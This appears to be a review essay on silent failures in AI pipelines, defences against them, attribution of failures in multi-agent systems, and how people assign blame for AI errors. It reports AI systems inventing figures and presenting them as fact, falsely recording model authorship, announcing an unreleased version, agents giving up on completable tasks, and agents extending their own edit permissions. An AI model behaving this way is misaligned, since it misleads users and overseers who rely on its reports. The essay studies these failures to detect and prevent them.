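Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" because the system turns an internal error into a believable false statement. After a crash, the user would have known that something was missing, but here the user received an article on a plausible subject at the usual time.

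Wu divides the causes of each failure into a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer. The trigger is the event that starts the failure, in this case the malformed character. The amplifier is a design flaw that lets the problem spread, such as using one channel for both results and error messages. The concealer is the missing check that would have exposed the failure. Nothing in this system checked whether the article was based on real findings, and all the system's tests passed.

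The division helps in choosing a repair. Removing the malformed character would have fixed that night's job, but the next broken web page could have caused another false article. The most important repair was a three-character code change that sent error messages to the proper channel, and it works for any trigger that produces an error message at that point. In the bookkeeping pipeline, the firm could replace the file reader that failed on the courier's bill, but other readers fail too, so it would do better to make the process stop when a page is empty.

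Only four of the 22 failures involved invented content, and in one of these the content came from a simple script. After its model failed, the script sent leftover headings as a weekly review and recorded that the model had written them. The largest group, with eight cases, consisted of forgotten set-up steps and faulty diagnostic tools. In the longest case, backups to an external drive failed for 60 days because macOS denied scheduled programs access to the drive. macOS also blocked several of the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the software recorded this as normal.

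A person reading the system's messages discovered about 70% of the failures, for instance by noticing that a digest looked shallow or that an expected analysis had not arrived. The tests discovered almost none. Wu acknowledges that this comparison is partly circular, because the collection excludes failures that the tests caught at once. It also excludes failures that nobody has noticed yet, so some failures may go undetected for more than 60 days.

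The study covers one system on one computer. Wu and Claude classified the failures with no independent check, and Claude also helped to build the system and write the incident reports and the paper. An unusually attentive owner may explain part of the 70%. The documented cases are good evidence that such failures happen, but the percentages may be very different elsewhere.

### What different defences catch

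The assistant's checks worked much better against old failures than new ones. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the checks already in place could not have fully prevented any of them, though they could have given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. A firm therefore needs several defences that fail in different ways.

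| Defence | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the original | Lost, altered or miscalculated content | The right calculation of the wrong thing |
| Labels showing where information came from | Guesses and error messages that a later step would treat as facts | False information from a correctly labelled source |
| Deliberate faults | Alarms and checks that do not work | Kinds of failure that nobody thought to try |
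| A person reading the output | Missing, strange or implausible messages | Plausible errors when the evidence is elsewhere |

#### Comparison with the original

Automatic recalculation worked very well in one experiment. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, planted 138 wrong numbers in research papers that Claude models then revised. For each number it wrote, the model also had to write a short program that recalculated it from the raw data. If the paper gives a value v with d decimal places and the program returns r, the number passes when

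|r − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ.

The value calculated from the data must round to the value in the paper. If the paper gives 84.8% and the data give 81.8421%, the difference is almost 3 percentage points, far above the permitted 0.05.

The main model left as many planted errors in the papers when the check was an optional tool as it did with no check, but none remained when the check ran automatically after every edit. Review by another model was a poor substitute for the automatic check. When a paper contained five wrong numbers, AI reviewers quoted them in more than nine out of ten reviews but lowered the paper's score by at most about 3 points out of 100. A pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring draft could therefore easily keep the errors.

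Recalculating the total won't reveal the missing €310, because a program that adds up the three extracted amounts will get €2,690 every time. Nguyen and Bagci give a similar example, in which a program counts 14 series of results when the sentence means 12 distinct ones. The bookkeeping pipeline needs to check the extracted amounts against the emails, which would show that there are four bills but only three amounts.

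Checking numbers against stored values is easier than recalculating them but less reliable. Nguyen and Bagci point out that such a lookup rejects correct results that a model has newly calculated, and accepts wrong ones that happen to be close to a stored value. *PatchWrite* (2026), whose author is affiliated with the writing platform under study, examined 157 automatic checks on real drafts and found that 45 failed, always because a number in a table did not appear in the stored logs, though some of those numbers may have been correct.

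A comparison can also protect the parts of a document that should stay the same. *RevGuard* (2026) describes software that ties each AI edit to one version of a document and to a list of what the agent may change. The agent can preview and undo an edit, but it can't quietly extend its own permission. Without such rules, software that merges two people's changes may report success because the changes don't overlap in the text. In a separate experiment, some of these clean merges let through unauthorised changes that the researchers had planted.

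Translators have long checked translations by translating them back into the original language. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), which concerns manuals for farm machinery, summarises the mixed evidence for this method. In a study with 52 users, seeing the back-translation raised their confidence but did not improve their translations. An early example with the idiom "tit for tat" showed that a bad translation can produce a perfect back-translation. But in a study with physicians, back-translation caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic estimate of quality did.

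#### When the checker is wrong

Adding another model to check the work can make results worse. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested Jev, a checking component, on spreadsheet tasks. Jev raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 mini from 60.0% to 66.4% but lowered that of the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol from 87.9% to 81.1%. In one task, it rejected a spreadsheet because of cells that were blank on purpose.

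A checker that improves a weaker model's results can make a stronger model's results worse. Suppose a checker leads to the repair of 30% of wrong results but spoils 10% of right ones. A model that is right 60% of the time gains 12 percentage points and loses 6, ending at 66%. A model that is right 88% of the time gains 3.6 points and loses 8.8, ending at about 83%. As models improve, a checker has fewer errors to find and more correct work to damage, so it needs a lower rate of false alarms to improve results overall.

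A correction step can also introduce errors that the next step then uses. *When Simpler Is Better* (2026) tested ways of translating medieval Latin manuscripts, including one in which a model corrected the transcribed text before another model translated it. The correcting model sometimes got stuck repeating characters. On a measure of overlap with a reference translation, those translations averaged 19.5, compared with 26.6 for the rest. The repetition occurred in only 0.6% of samples, so it explains little of the gap between this version and a simpler one. The rest of the gap may be partly due to small inventions by the correcting model, which are much harder to spot than repeated characters.

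#### Labels and deliberate faults

Labels address a different weakness. A model may receive notes, guesses and error messages as one continuous text. In one of Wu's cases, a model received an accurate list of recent research papers that suited the user's project, but the list was not labeled as background. The model concluded that the project must have been released, and it announced a version that existed only in internal notes.

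Wu's system now rates sources on a five-level credibility scale, and its prompts require labels such as "weak association" on claims that connect different subjects. After Wu introduced such measures, the speculative patterns they targeted became 53–92% less common in one job. These patterns included long causal chains and conclusions introduced by "therefore". The improvement is hard to interpret, because a model can stop writing "therefore" without becoming more accurate.

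Records of edits can serve a similar purpose. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) describes a writing system that stores the exact request behind each AI edit, along with the document before and after it. Such a record would show when a figure changed and what the user had asked for, but not whether the new figure is right. It would also help investigators trying to identify the faulty step.

Every automatic defence can fail silently. Wu therefore tests each new check by deliberately causing the problem it should detect. One of these tests got no response, and the investigation found 67 older checks that had been running an empty command for months and passing every time. The bookkeeper's firm could run a similar test by sending an unreadable bill through the pipeline once a month and seeing whether anyone receives a warning.

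#### Reading the output

Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the assistant's messages as a user would, with no programming allowed, and reports that this still finds more failures than the automatic checks. It can catch problems nobody anticipated, because a reader can notice that a message is odd without a list of possible faults. It may be possible to automate part of this work. A model that reviews the previous day's messages has found real faults in Wu's system, including invented content, but it also had faults of its own and once reported that a complete text was cut off.

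People tend to check less carefully when a system is usually right. In the bookkeeping pipeline, a careful manager would notice a blank page or a total of €26, but would have to open the emails to find the courier's bill.

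## When a chain of AI agents fails, can the step that caused it be found?

Suppose the manager does open the emails and finds the courier's bill. A file reader, two models and a payment program all handled the bills, and the firm needs to know which to repair. Researchers use the term failure attribution for identifying the agent and the step that caused a pipeline to fail. When today's best models read the record of a failed run, they identify the right agent in at least two-thirds of cases. They identify the right step in about half of short runs and two-fifths of long ones. Better models will not fully solve the problem, because experts also disagree about which step was at fault, and many failures have no single decisive step.

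### Two definitions of the decisive step

In an invented example, a chain of agents writes a market report. At step 3, a researcher agent can't find a sales figure and makes one up. At step 5, a verifier agent approves the figure, though its instructions were to check every figure against its source. At step 6, a writer agent publishes the report.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as a formula. Let τ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run as it would have gone if somebody had corrected step i and let the agents carry on from there, and let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The decisive step is then

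i* = min{ i : Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 }.

The report would have been sound if the researcher had stated at step 3 that it had no figure, if the verifier had rejected the figure at step 5, or if the writer had left it out at step 6. The earliest of these corrections is at step 3, so this "earliest-fix" definition makes the researcher responsible.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point at which failure became inevitable. In their view, a mistake is not yet decisive if a later agent has the job of catching it. After step 3, the report could still be corrected because the verifier had yet to check it. Failure became inevitable when the verifier passed the figure at step 5, so under this "missed-check" definition that step is decisive and the verifier is responsible.

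The definitions differ on whether an agent may rely on a later one to catch its mistakes, and nothing that happened in the run can settle that. The report was still recoverable after step 5, since the writer might have noticed that the figure had no source. Under Chen and colleagues' formal definition, failure is inevitable only when every possible continuation fails, so on that wording alone the decisive step could be step 6. Step 5 is the decisive step only if we add that checking figures was the verifier's job and not the writer's, which means the missed-check definition includes a judgement about each agent's duty. If the verifier had been told to check only the spelling, the agents could have produced exactly the same text, but the researcher would be responsible under both definitions.

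For repairs, the choice of definition may not matter much. Suppose the researcher invents a figure in 5% of reports and the verifier misses 80% of the invented figures, so that 4% of reports go out with one. Halving either rate would bring this down to 2%, so the firm can choose the cheaper repair. The choice of definition is also unnecessary under Wu's division of failures into triggers, amplifiers and concealers, since the invented figure can be the trigger and the failed check the concealer.

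Sometimes no single correction would have prevented the failure. If the researcher invents two figures at different steps, correcting either one leaves the report wrong. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the earliest-fix definition to such cases by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. That requires a way to measure how badly a run failed, and two equally serious invented figures would still tie.

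Other failures happen because an agent did not do something. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 596 failed runs in which agents served simulated airline and shop customers. They searched each run for the earliest database change that made the right result impossible, and found one in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped or transferred the customer to a human while it could still have completed the task. Such a run has no decisive step in the strict sense, so the researchers label the point where the agent gave up. Similarly, no step made the correct total impossible for the courier's bill, because someone can still add the €310 as long as the email is in the inbox.

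### How often people and models find the step

Zhang and colleagues' data set, Who&When, was the first major test of automated failure attribution. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Each annotator spent 23 to 31 hours labelling the runs and was unsure about 15–30% of the labels. The best automated method for identifying the agent that caused the failure was right 53.5% of the time, while the best method for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, choosing a step at random was right 19.1% of the time on the shorter runs, slightly more often than any of the three original methods of prompting a model.

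One reason for the low scores is that the Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. If a log shows only that the verifier wrote "approved", an investigator can't tell whether the verifier had seen the source or whether its instructions mentioned figures. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs. They built a new test, TraceElephant, with complete records of 220 failures from three agent systems, and measured the effect of withholding parts of those records.

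| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The trace without the description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| The trace without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Only the agents' outputs | 54% | 17% |

The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, and it had the correct answer to each task, or the results of software tests, to compare with the run. Without those answers and test results, its scores on full traces fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in one of the systems, Magentic-One, where a central agent plans and replans the work. The method found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of Magentic-One's runs but only 8% of those in the first third, probably because a bad plan can look reasonable until something later goes wrong.

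People also disagree about which step caused a failure. Three experienced developers labelled the TraceElephant failures, using the same definition and the full traces. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their first, independent labels scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, so the published labels don't show how many cases were uncertain. A model gets no credit for choosing a step that one developer originally preferred but the group later rejected.

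People can disagree much more when they are given no common definition. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three screened experts marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs. They were not told what a correct run should look like, and they differed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and so marks the decision to write code as the mistake, while another finds that decision acceptable.

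In and colleagues conclude that models score low mainly because the tests accept only one answer. When they asked models several times, the models found steps that different experts had marked and gave similar reasons. The criticism is fair, although guessing several times also raises the chance of matching one of several accepted answers. A developer could start with the steps that every expert or model marks and treat the rest as possible weak points.

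Newer models do considerably better on the original test. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on Who&When transcripts. GPT-5.6 Terra found the step most often on short runs, which average nine steps, with 52.4% correct. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on long runs, which average 29 steps, with 39.3%. Claude Opus 5 was best at finding the agent, with 66.7% on short runs and 82.1% on long ones. There were only 63 short and 28 long runs, so one more correct answer on a long run adds 3.6 points, and the ranking of the models means little. The logs again contained only outputs, and the models might do better with full traces.

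Special methods can also help find the step. Liao and colleagues had GPT-4o map how information passed between steps, pick up to four possible causes and judge which correction would have made the run succeed. This raised its accuracy to 50.0% on short runs and 32.8% on long ones, not far below what newer models achieve when asked directly. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to find the step that caused a failure. On a different set of failures, it found 63.3% of these steps, compared with 32.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

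An attribution tool can score well because of how the test data were labeled. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule which always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67–96% of the time in the data they tested. When an agent gives up, the label is by convention placed near the end of the run, so the rule does very well on those failures. On failures whose decisive step the researchers could confirm by replaying the run, the rule did hardly better than chance. A developer choosing an attribution tool should therefore check how much it improves on such a rule.

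### Looking for the step in a model's activity

A model that names the wrong step may still contain information about the right one. Zheng and colleagues looked for it in seven small open models with up to 7 billion weights. They ran each transcript through a model once and recorded the activity in its network at the end of every step. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that turns these values into a score:

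s = w · x + b.

Here x is the list of activity values for one step, each rescaled to a similar range. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that steps labelled as the mistake get high scores and other steps get low ones. For a new transcript, the probe picks the step with the highest score.

| Method | Right step on short runs, seven models | Right step on long runs, seven models |
|---|---|---|
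| Best of three ways of asking | 11.1–23.8% | 3.6–17.9% |
| Linear probe | 36.5–47.6% | 17.9–28.6% |
| Grafting | 22.2–38.1% | 10.7–28.6% |

Zheng and colleagues call the difference between the first two rows a "knows-but-won't-say gap". The evidence does not fully support that name, because the probe learned from labelled failures, while the models that answered in words had no such examples. Some of the probe's advantage may come from learning where the labelled steps usually occur, and the comparison does not include a rule based only on position.

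Grafting, in the last row, is better evidence that the models can use the information. Attention heads are the parts of a network that carry information from one place in the text to another, and the researchers identified those that tended to focus on the mistaken step. When the model was about to answer, they took a vote among these heads and strengthened the winning step's number in the model's output. This beat the best way of asking in all 14 combinations of model and run length. Grafting too needed labelled examples to choose the heads, but it didn't need a label for the transcript under investigation.

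Neither technique yet outperforms a large model at finding the step that caused a failure. On short runs, the best probe found 47.6% of these steps, while GPT-5.6 Terra's ordinary answers identified 52.4%. Both techniques also need access to a model's weights, but a firm whose agents run on a closed model could apply them to a small open model that reads the transcript.

Internal activity may be more useful for noticing that a run has failed. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far an agent's activity departed from its activity in successful runs, a method that needs no labelled failures. This measure ranked a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one 79% of the time, compared with 64% for transcript length and 55% for wording. That figure fell to 62% for failures without any tool error. When the agent had given up, the methods they tested for identifying the step that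 caused the failure did no better than always choosing the last step.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

Both definitions of the decisive step depend on what would have happened if something had been different, which a reader of the trace can only estimate. *VERSE* (2026), a study of programming agents, found that reading a trace identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step that caused it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that anyone who blames an earlier step should run the alternative. The investigator restores the system to the moment before that step, changes only the step and lets the same agent continue. Repeating the whole task would be expensive, and *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that the result would be hard to interpret because the later steps may differ for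 unrelated reasons.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used this method to test how well 13 models diagnose failures. The failed agents had worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, handling refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Each model read a failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The researchers restored the run to that point, carried out the new action and let the original agent finish the task five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action. The score, in percentage points, is

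repair = 100 × (successes with the new action − successes with the original action) / 5.

The subtraction matters because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps without changing anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the subtraction, a useless diagnosis would often have appeared to help.

In one run of 44 steps, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email was missing or incomplete. The 13 models proposed these changes:

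| Proposed change | Models | Successes with the change | Successes without it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a better email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a better email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: raise a refund from 2.66 to 12.26 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

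The results show a weakness in the earliest-fix definition, which assumes that a correction either saves the task or does not. Looking up the right order at step 34 saved the task three times out of five. If that success rate is enough, the decisive step is 34 or earlier, but if a correction has to work at least four times out of five, the evidence points to step 43. Five attempts are also very few. Even if the lookup made no difference, all three successes would occur in the runs with the lookup about one time in 12.

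Grok 4.7 had the highest average repair over all 62 failures, at 51.3 points, but none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model and may have needed more than one change. Agreement between models was a useful but imperfect guide. The average repair was 48.1 points when a model chose the step that the other models chose most often, and 30.5 when it chose a different one.

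Chen and colleagues used a more limited replay on TraceElephant. A model proposed up to three suspect steps, and the researchers changed the input to each one and checked the next three steps for improvement. This raised the share of steps identified correctly only from 30.3% to 33.3%. They did not run the tasks to the end because many failures came from the system's overall design, so correcting one step might not have made the task succeed.

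### What a replay needs from the logs

A transcript is not enough to replay a run faithfully. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment where tools failed at random, as web services sometimes do. They saved the state of 24 runs partway through and restored each one five times. The restored copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The five copies of each run always behaved identically, so their agreement did not show that they had reproduced the original.

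The saved state did not include the position of the random number generator. The restored copies therefore started the random number sequence from the beginning, while the original run had already used part of it, so different tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved the position as well, all 24 runs matched. The final result was the same in every case, so a check that compared only outcomes would have missed the problem. A fixed program made the decisions in this experiment, and it is unknown how much such differences would change an AI agent's behaviour.

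An investigator who wants to replay a run therefore needs several kinds of record.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Everything each agent received, including its instructions | Establishing what the agent could have known and what its job was |
| Every output, tool call and tool result | Following an error from step to step and rebuilding the run up to a chosen point |
| The model versions, settings, prompts and tools | Continuing with the same agents |
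| Files and databases as they stood before each step | Returning the system to its earlier state |
| The position of any random number generator | Repeating chance events such as tool failures |

Chen and colleagues collected most of the first two kinds automatically, with a small program that copied every request and response between the agents and the model. A firm could do the same, but it would have to start copying before anything went wrong, regardless of which logs the law requires it to keep. It would also have to protect the copies, because they would contain its customers' invoices and emails.

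Even with good logs, an investigator may be unable to repeat a run exactly, because a customer can't reset the random numbers inside a model that runs on another company's servers. The investigator then has to run each version many times and compare success rates. A replay also must not send payments or emails again. Canale and Soulis compared success rates over five attempts per version, and their shop was simulated, so a replay could not send a real refund or email.

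Correcting an agent's message may also leave its other actions in place. If the researcher agent had also saved its invented figure in a shared spreadsheet, an investigator who replaced only the message would restart the run with the false figure still in the file. The report might fail again, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the researcher agent didn't cause the failure. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the investigator has to start the replay before the agent wrote to the spreadsheet, or correct both the message and the file.

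An investigator can't use replays, even perfect ones, to choose between the two definitions. In the market report example, a replay would succeed if step 3, step 5 or step 6 were corrected. This would show that each agent could have prevented the failure, but not which of them should have. To determine that, an investigator has to read the agents' instructions and decide what each agent should have been able to rely on the others to do.

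An investigator also knows that the run failed, which the verifier at step 5 did not. Canale and Soulis measured how much this can matter by having models supervise recorded runs as they unfolded. A supervisor saw each irreversible action before it took effect and could replace one action per run, without knowing whether the run would succeed. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol achieved a repair of 45.2 points in hindsight but 30.6 as a live supervisor. It often used its one replacement too early, telling the agent to read another document, and the agent then made the same mistake. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two roles. But for some models, locating a mistake afterwards is easier than preventing it, so a verifier that missed an error may have had a harder task than it appears from the trace.

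## Whom do people blame for an AI error, and whom should they?

After finding the faulty step, an investigator still has to decide who deserves the blame. Most people judge without waiting for an investigation. In experiments, they usually put most of the blame on humans and companies. They blame the AI more when it seems to have made its own choices, and they also blame human supervisors who had little chance to step in. Philosophers have argued for more than 20 years about whether anyone deserves blame when a system does something its makers could not predict.

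### How much the machine decides

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had British and American participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts and rate the blame on the AI and on its user separately, from 0 to 100. The researchers varied how much the user had decided.

| What the user decided | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
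|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| To make money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither the goal nor the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Just over 50 people read each version, and all three differences in blame between the user and the AI are statistically significant. Participants shifted blame to the AI once it chose the method, but letting it also choose the goal made almost no difference.

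The researchers also swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack the accounts. The human scored about 94 for blame, 20 points more than the AI had for the same decision. Other studies do not always find that people judge humans more harshly. *The Double Standard of Ownership* cites research in which people blamed artificial agents less than humans, but also notes that people often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* found no significant difference in how much responsibility people gave a human, robot or computer partner.

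People may also blame someone less when a story involves more parties. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the blame rating for the user, who had asked only for money, was 28.2 instead of 49.7. The user had done the same thing in both versions, and participants did not have to divide a fixed total of blame. The two groups came from separate studies and differed in average age by almost eight years, so the description may not explain the whole gap. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's.

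### The human beside the machine

Working with an AI can make a person look more responsible for a shared mistake. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. They were not told which member was at fault. They rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI than when it was a human, a small to fairly large effect (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations). The difference appeared even when participants imagined being the human in the team. Nyilasy and colleagues think it arises because people see the AI as less free to depart from its instructions.

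Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, seem to have found the opposite. They had 300 people read about a legal recommendation that turned out to be wrong, then rate responsibility on a seven-point scale. Participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 when the AI had only searched and organised documents, 4.44 when it had drafted the recommendation, and 3.87 when it had done most of the analysis. Their rating of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76.

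The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues changed who did the other half of the same job, while Liu and Li changed how much of the job the AI did. A bookkeeper could look more responsible working beside an AI than beside a colleague, but less responsible as the AI takes over more of the work. Liu and Li also changed the reviewer's authority and opportunities to intervene along with the AI's share of the work, so their experiment cannot show which of these changes mattered.

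*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* describes experiments in which observers held people more responsible for an AI's errors if the machine had a manual mode. They did so even when the person had no time or ability to take control, as in some crashes of self-driving cars.

Supervisors' own sense of responsibility also depends on whether they seem to have a choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software blocked some of the six possible actions, leaving some participants with only one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. People with one available action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Many people felt responsible after a crash they could not have prevented. However,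 people with several options had also made more wrong choices in the first nine emergencies, which may have added to their sense of responsibility.

Observers sometimes blame the user for giving poor instructions. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) who knew more about AI often attributed its bad behaviour to the user's prompt. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, which reports an experiment with 1,802 people in four countries, found that British participants blamed people more for harmful text written with a language model than for harmful text written without one.

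### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

Companies often give their assistants human names and personalities, which may affect how people divide blame. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, told 101 people about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Participants who read that the AI was called Tony and liked playing the guitar assigned 10.2% of the responsibility to the AI and 23.2% to the company. Those who read no such description assigned 5.8% to the AI and 29.5% to the company. Both differences only just reached significance, even on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. In another experiment, where participants rated each party separately, a human-like description again raised the blame on the AI but did not lower the blame on the company. The company's share may therefore have fallen only because the shares had to add up to 100%.

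Jurors sometimes have to divide fault in this way, but they cannot assign any of it to an AI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined who gets the AI's share instead. The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, such as one in which an AI deleted a company's data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the user and the AI. Of the 190 whose answers passed a check, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and had everyone divide the fault again without it.

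Three jurors gave identical first answers about a leaked manuscript, then redistributed the AI's 15% in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Company takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| All other shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Victim and user take more than their proportion | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

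If the AI's share is a per cent, growing in proportion turns another party's share s into

100s / (100 − a).

The victim's 10% therefore becomes 11.8%. By that standard, jurors shifted extra blame to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers that had blamed the AI (27%). If the company should have taken the AI's whole share, they did so in 71 of 97 (73%). The lower figure is better evidence of a tendency to burden victims and users, because the higher one depends on the view that the company should take all of the AI's blame. Nguyen and colleagues defend that view by arguing that a company generally answers for its employees' mistakes at work, and that if it did not have to answer for an AI doing the same job, it could escape responsibility by replacing its staff.

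The jurors mostly assigned fault in line with their other judgements about the parties. They stated whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, the jurors gave at least as much fault to the one that met more of the conditions of duty and ability in 84% of comparisons. Shuffling the shares of fault at random would have produced 58%.

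Philosophers usually set similar conditions for fair blame. As Faas and colleagues summarise them, a person is responsible for a bad outcome only if their actions contributed to it and they understood the situation well enough. AI errors make both conditions hard to check.

### Four barriers to accountability

In her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for harm involving computers. All four could arise in a dispute about the bookkeeper's missing €310.

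She called one barrier the problem of "many hands". The developer of the model, the seller of the assistant, the programmer of the file reader and the bookkeeper each contribute only a part and can blame the others. Another barrier is the belief that bugs are normal, which makes a harmful bug look like bad luck even when ordinary care would have prevented it. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" can have the same effect. People also use the computer as a scapegoat, and companies claim ownership of their software while using licence terms to refuse liability for what it does.

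Even in such cases, Nissenbaum recommended presuming that somebody is accountable until a careful inquiry shows otherwise. The number of people involved does not have to reduce the blame on each of them. If the seller skipped its tests and the programmer ignored a known fault, neither was less careless because of the other. Carro and Lagnado's participants seem to have reasoned differently when they blamed the user less for giving the same instruction to an AI with two components.

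Joo describes a real case of scapegoating. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center gave early COVID-19 vaccine doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, though the list included some administrators and remote workers. Its leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms". Some protesting residents also blamed the software, chanting "Algorithm sucks".

Hill, in *Articulation of Decision Responsibility*, objects to saying that a program decides, because a program "does not make decisions" and only carries out decisions that people made earlier. One of Hill's examples is COMPAS, software that scores how likely offenders are to commit another crime. People at the company that produced it chose the factors and how much each should count. Saying that the software "decides" who is dangerous hides those people's role. Hill suggests the wording "the result of the programmed assumptions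 is that…", but admits that such phrases are awkward.

The complaint is persuasive for a formula that people wrote, but less so for a learned model. Hill replies that designers still choose the training examples and the patterns to look for. But nobody programmed the wolf classifier to look for snow, so it would be more accurate to write that a company trained it on winter photographs and released it without testing it on summer ones.

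### Is there a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. The manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine can usually do this. But a machine that learns can acquire rules that its manufacturer never wrote and its operator cannot read, so sometimes nobody can predict and control it well enough to be responsible.

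Matthias was thinking of machines that keep learning while in use. Most current assistants keep the same weights after release, so developers can test the same model that customers will use. This narrows the responsibility gap but does not close it, because no feasible amount of testing reveals every rare error.

#### Choosing to use an unpredictable system

One reply is that people can be responsible for choosing to use such a system, even if they could not predict what it would do. Someone who lets their aggressive dog run loose in a park is to blame if it bites, even if they did not know whom it would bite. Likewise, a firm has chosen to take a risk if it lets software pay its bills and does not check the totals against the emails.

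This reply works well when the choice was careless. But suppose the firm carefully replaces an assistant that leaves 40 undetected errors a year with one that leaves 10. That was a good decision, and nobody deserves blame merely because 10 errors remain. The firm may still owe its suppliers an explanation, a correction and the missing money. So Matthias's gap is real if responsibility means blame, but it is not unique to learning machines, since a patient can die even when the surgeon was careful. The gap is much smaller if responsibility means having to explain an error and put it right.

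#### Assigning responsibility in advance

In 2015, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed a second reply, that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. Someone who freely takes on this role, knowing the risks, has little reason to complain later about being held responsible.

The arrangement ensures that somebody will answer for an error, but if that person had no way to prevent it, they are not guilty and have only been named in advance as a scapegoat. The arrangement is fairer if the supervisor has real power to prevent errors. To answer for every payment, the bookkeeper needs access to the original emails, time to read them and authority to stop the payment program. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer supervisors "pseudo-choices", which look like control but cannot change the outcome.

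#### Tolerating some gaps

John Danaher, another philosopher, has argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. Some decisions are tragic, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator. The person deciding may feel guilty either way, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare them that burden.

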